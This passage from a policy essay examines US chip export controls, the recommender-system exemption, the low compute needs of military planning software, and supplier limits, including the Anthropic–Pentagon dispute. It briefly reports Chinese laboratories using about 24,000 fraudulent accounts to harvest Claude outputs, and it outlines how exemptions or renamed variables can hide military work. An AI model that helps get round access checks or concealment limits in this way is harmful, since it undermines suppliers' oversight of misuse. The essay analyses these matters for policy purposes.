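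The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work and copy data as one system. A company might therefore rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected suppliers. This would be a poor way to train one large language model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. It would suit reinforcement learning in a simulator much better, since thousands of copies of a scenario can run separately and send back results occasionally.

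### The exemption for recommender systems

The rule mostly depends on hardware and ownership, so a Chinese hospital and a Chinese missile designer face the same limit. Its only exemption based on purpose is for "commercial recommender systems", such as those used by online retailers and social media companies.

Even if lawyers define the term carefully, data centre operators have to apply it to work they may not be able to see. They know how many chips a customer uses, how much power the chips draw and how much data moves between them. But many customers rent whole machines and encrypt what they store, so the operators never read the code.

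Those outside signs used to be more informative. Older recommenders spend much of their time looking up entries in large tables of users and products, so their pattern of activity differs from that of language model training. Newer recommenders produce a much more similar pattern. In 2024 engineers at Meta described one with 1.5 trillion parameters, built on a relative of the transformer. An operator who relied on power and traffic might well mistake such a system for a language model, or accept a language model as a recommender.

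Reading the code would not always settle the question either. One program sorts videos by how likely a viewer is to watch them, and another sorts targets by how much a commander would gain from destroying them. Both take a list, predict a value for each item and put the highest first. The word "commercial" has to distinguish them, and an outsider can judge whether a program is commercial mainly by who the customer is. A shop with a public website and millions of visitors, for example, has an obvious use for a program that recommends products.

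A company that does both kinds of work is much harder to judge. ByteDance, for example, recommends videos and also develops large language models. Suppose a similar company owns 10,000 chips at home and uses half for recommendations and half for language models. It rents 5,000 similar chips abroad, moves its recommendations onto them and uses all 10,000 of its own for language models. It has told the data centre the truth and still doubled the computing power available for the work that the rule was meant to slow. BIS could reduce this problem by capping the exempt volume, but any cap low enough to make much difference would hurt the shops and video apps that the exemption protects.

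### Planning tools that need few chips

Most of the planning methods in earlier sections would not come near the threshold:

| Workload | Hardware | Approximate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning 400 interceptors to 400 missiles | An ordinary desktop for half a second | No restricted chip |
| Flying the Delft racing drone | The small chip that controls its motors | No restricted chip |
| Training Red Force Response for the air attack | One graphics processor for about sixteen hours | 16,000, if it was an H100 |
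| Running a language model the size of DeepSeek-V3 | One server with eight H200s | 127,000 |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 in five months | About 760 H800s | 12 million |

An ordinary desktop performs perhaps $10^{11}$ to $10^{12}$ operations a second, so the missile assignment takes fewer than $10^{12}$ in total. The drone's network has about ten thousand weights and runs 500 times a second, using roughly two operations per weight each time. That is about 10 million operations a second, and an H100 could do about a hundred million times as many.

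Training the drone's network also takes little computing power. Even a billion practice steps, each used ten times for learning at six operations per weight, would need about $6\times10^{14}$ operations. An H100 could do this in under two seconds, although simulating the flights would take longer.

Chip controls affect military planning mainly where it depends on a large language model, and mainly during training. A headquarters that uses a downloaded model can run it on about 1 per cent of the computing power that the November rule allows. It would need more to serve thousands of officers at once, or to run a model through millions of simulated battles.

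Caputo argues that if developers get better results by letting a model reason for longer, or by finding better methods, the size of the original training run becomes a poor guide to what the model can do, and more companies can compete at the frontier. Rules with a training threshold, such as the European Union's $10^{25}$ operations, would then miss important models. This problem affects the November rule less, because the rule counts all the computing power that a data centre supplies, whether the customer trains a model or runs one. Methods that need less computing power for training or running models would still weaken it.

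### What suppliers can see and forbid

A company that runs a language model on its own servers can check what customers ask for, and a request to plan an air campaign is usually recognisable from its wording. A company that sells solvers learns far less, because customers normally run the solver on their own machines. Even a supplier that hosts the solver online receives little more than coefficients and variable names, and a cautious customer can rename "tanker_17" to "x17". A ban on military use in a solver's contract therefore depends almost entirely on the customer's honesty.

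Suppliers can also check who their customers are. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by firms in countries where it does not offer its models, such as China. Determined users get round such checks. In February 2026 the company reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, so that they could train their own models on the answers. Anthropic could enforce its restrictions once it noticed the pattern, but the laboratories had already collected the answers.

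A supplier that releases model weights for download can restrict their use only through the licence. Meta's terms for Llama forbade military use when Chinese researchers built ChatBIT on it, and Meta could do little except say, in November 2024, that the use was unauthorised. That month it also announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Licences for free solvers rarely restrict what the software is used for. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, does not accept licences that exclude a field of use.

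Unlike export controls, supplier limits can bind the supplier's own government, which is also why they cause such bitter disputes.

### Google and Anthropic

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video project. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It needed nobody's permission to drop that pledge, and did so in February 2025. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together, including on national security.

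In July 2025 Anthropic put its limits into a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million, and its model Claude was soon in use on classified networks. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

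The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each. He argued that current models are not reliable enough to control weapons on their own. On surveillance, he said the law was outdated. Agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a model could assemble them into a picture of almost anybody's life.

Defence officials replied that they intended to do neither. They objected to a contractor deciding which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out, possibly while one was under way. Laws and the department's own policy already restrict surveillance and autonomous weapons, and voters can remove a president but not a company's directors.

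The argument from accountability is strong where the law covers the case. It is weaker for purchased data, where the law leaves so much open that "lawful" restricts very little. Amodei's argument about weapons will weaken as models become more reliable. The company would also find either restriction difficult to enforce, because a supplier may not be allowed to read what officers type on a classified network.

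On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out at the Defense Department. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding them probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law. The two provisional rulings left Anthropic shut out of defence contracts but free to work with other agencies while the cases went on. Some cooperation continued, and the company later reported to the government the cryptographic weaknesses it had found.

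### Whether customers simply go elsewhere

A common objection to all these measures is that they only move the customer to another supplier. Both disputes partly support this. Google's withdrawal did not end Maven, which Palantir now supplies. Within hours of the order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Defense Department's classified networks.

Mathematical software is even easier to replace. In 2020 the United States put Harbin Institute of Technology and Harbin Engineering University, both with close links to China's defence industry, on the Entity List. The American company MathWorks then stopped licensing MATLAB to them. MATLAB includes optimisation tools, but free Python libraries do much of the same work, and Chinese developers have since released competing products, as they did with the solver COPT.

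The objection is much weaker for chips. Chinese companies would be unlikely to rent Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore if domestic ones were as good and as plentiful. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. DeepSeek still went on to train a very good model, so the controls raised its costs without stopping it.

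Replacing a language model takes time even for a rich customer. The Defense Department allowed six months to remove Claude, which suggests that staff had built it into systems that would not work with a competitor's model straight away. Anthropic's refusal may also have influenced what OpenAI promised. OpenAI said that its agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, and that it would keep the models on cloud servers with its own safeguards. If those terms hold in practice, the department still faces some restrictions after changing suppliers.

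The delay from a restriction therefore varies greatly by product. It may be a few days for a solver, months for a language model that staff have built into their work, and years for the most advanced chips. But during a long delay, customers who cannot buy American chips have to buy Chinese ones, and their money helps Chinese manufacturers catch up.
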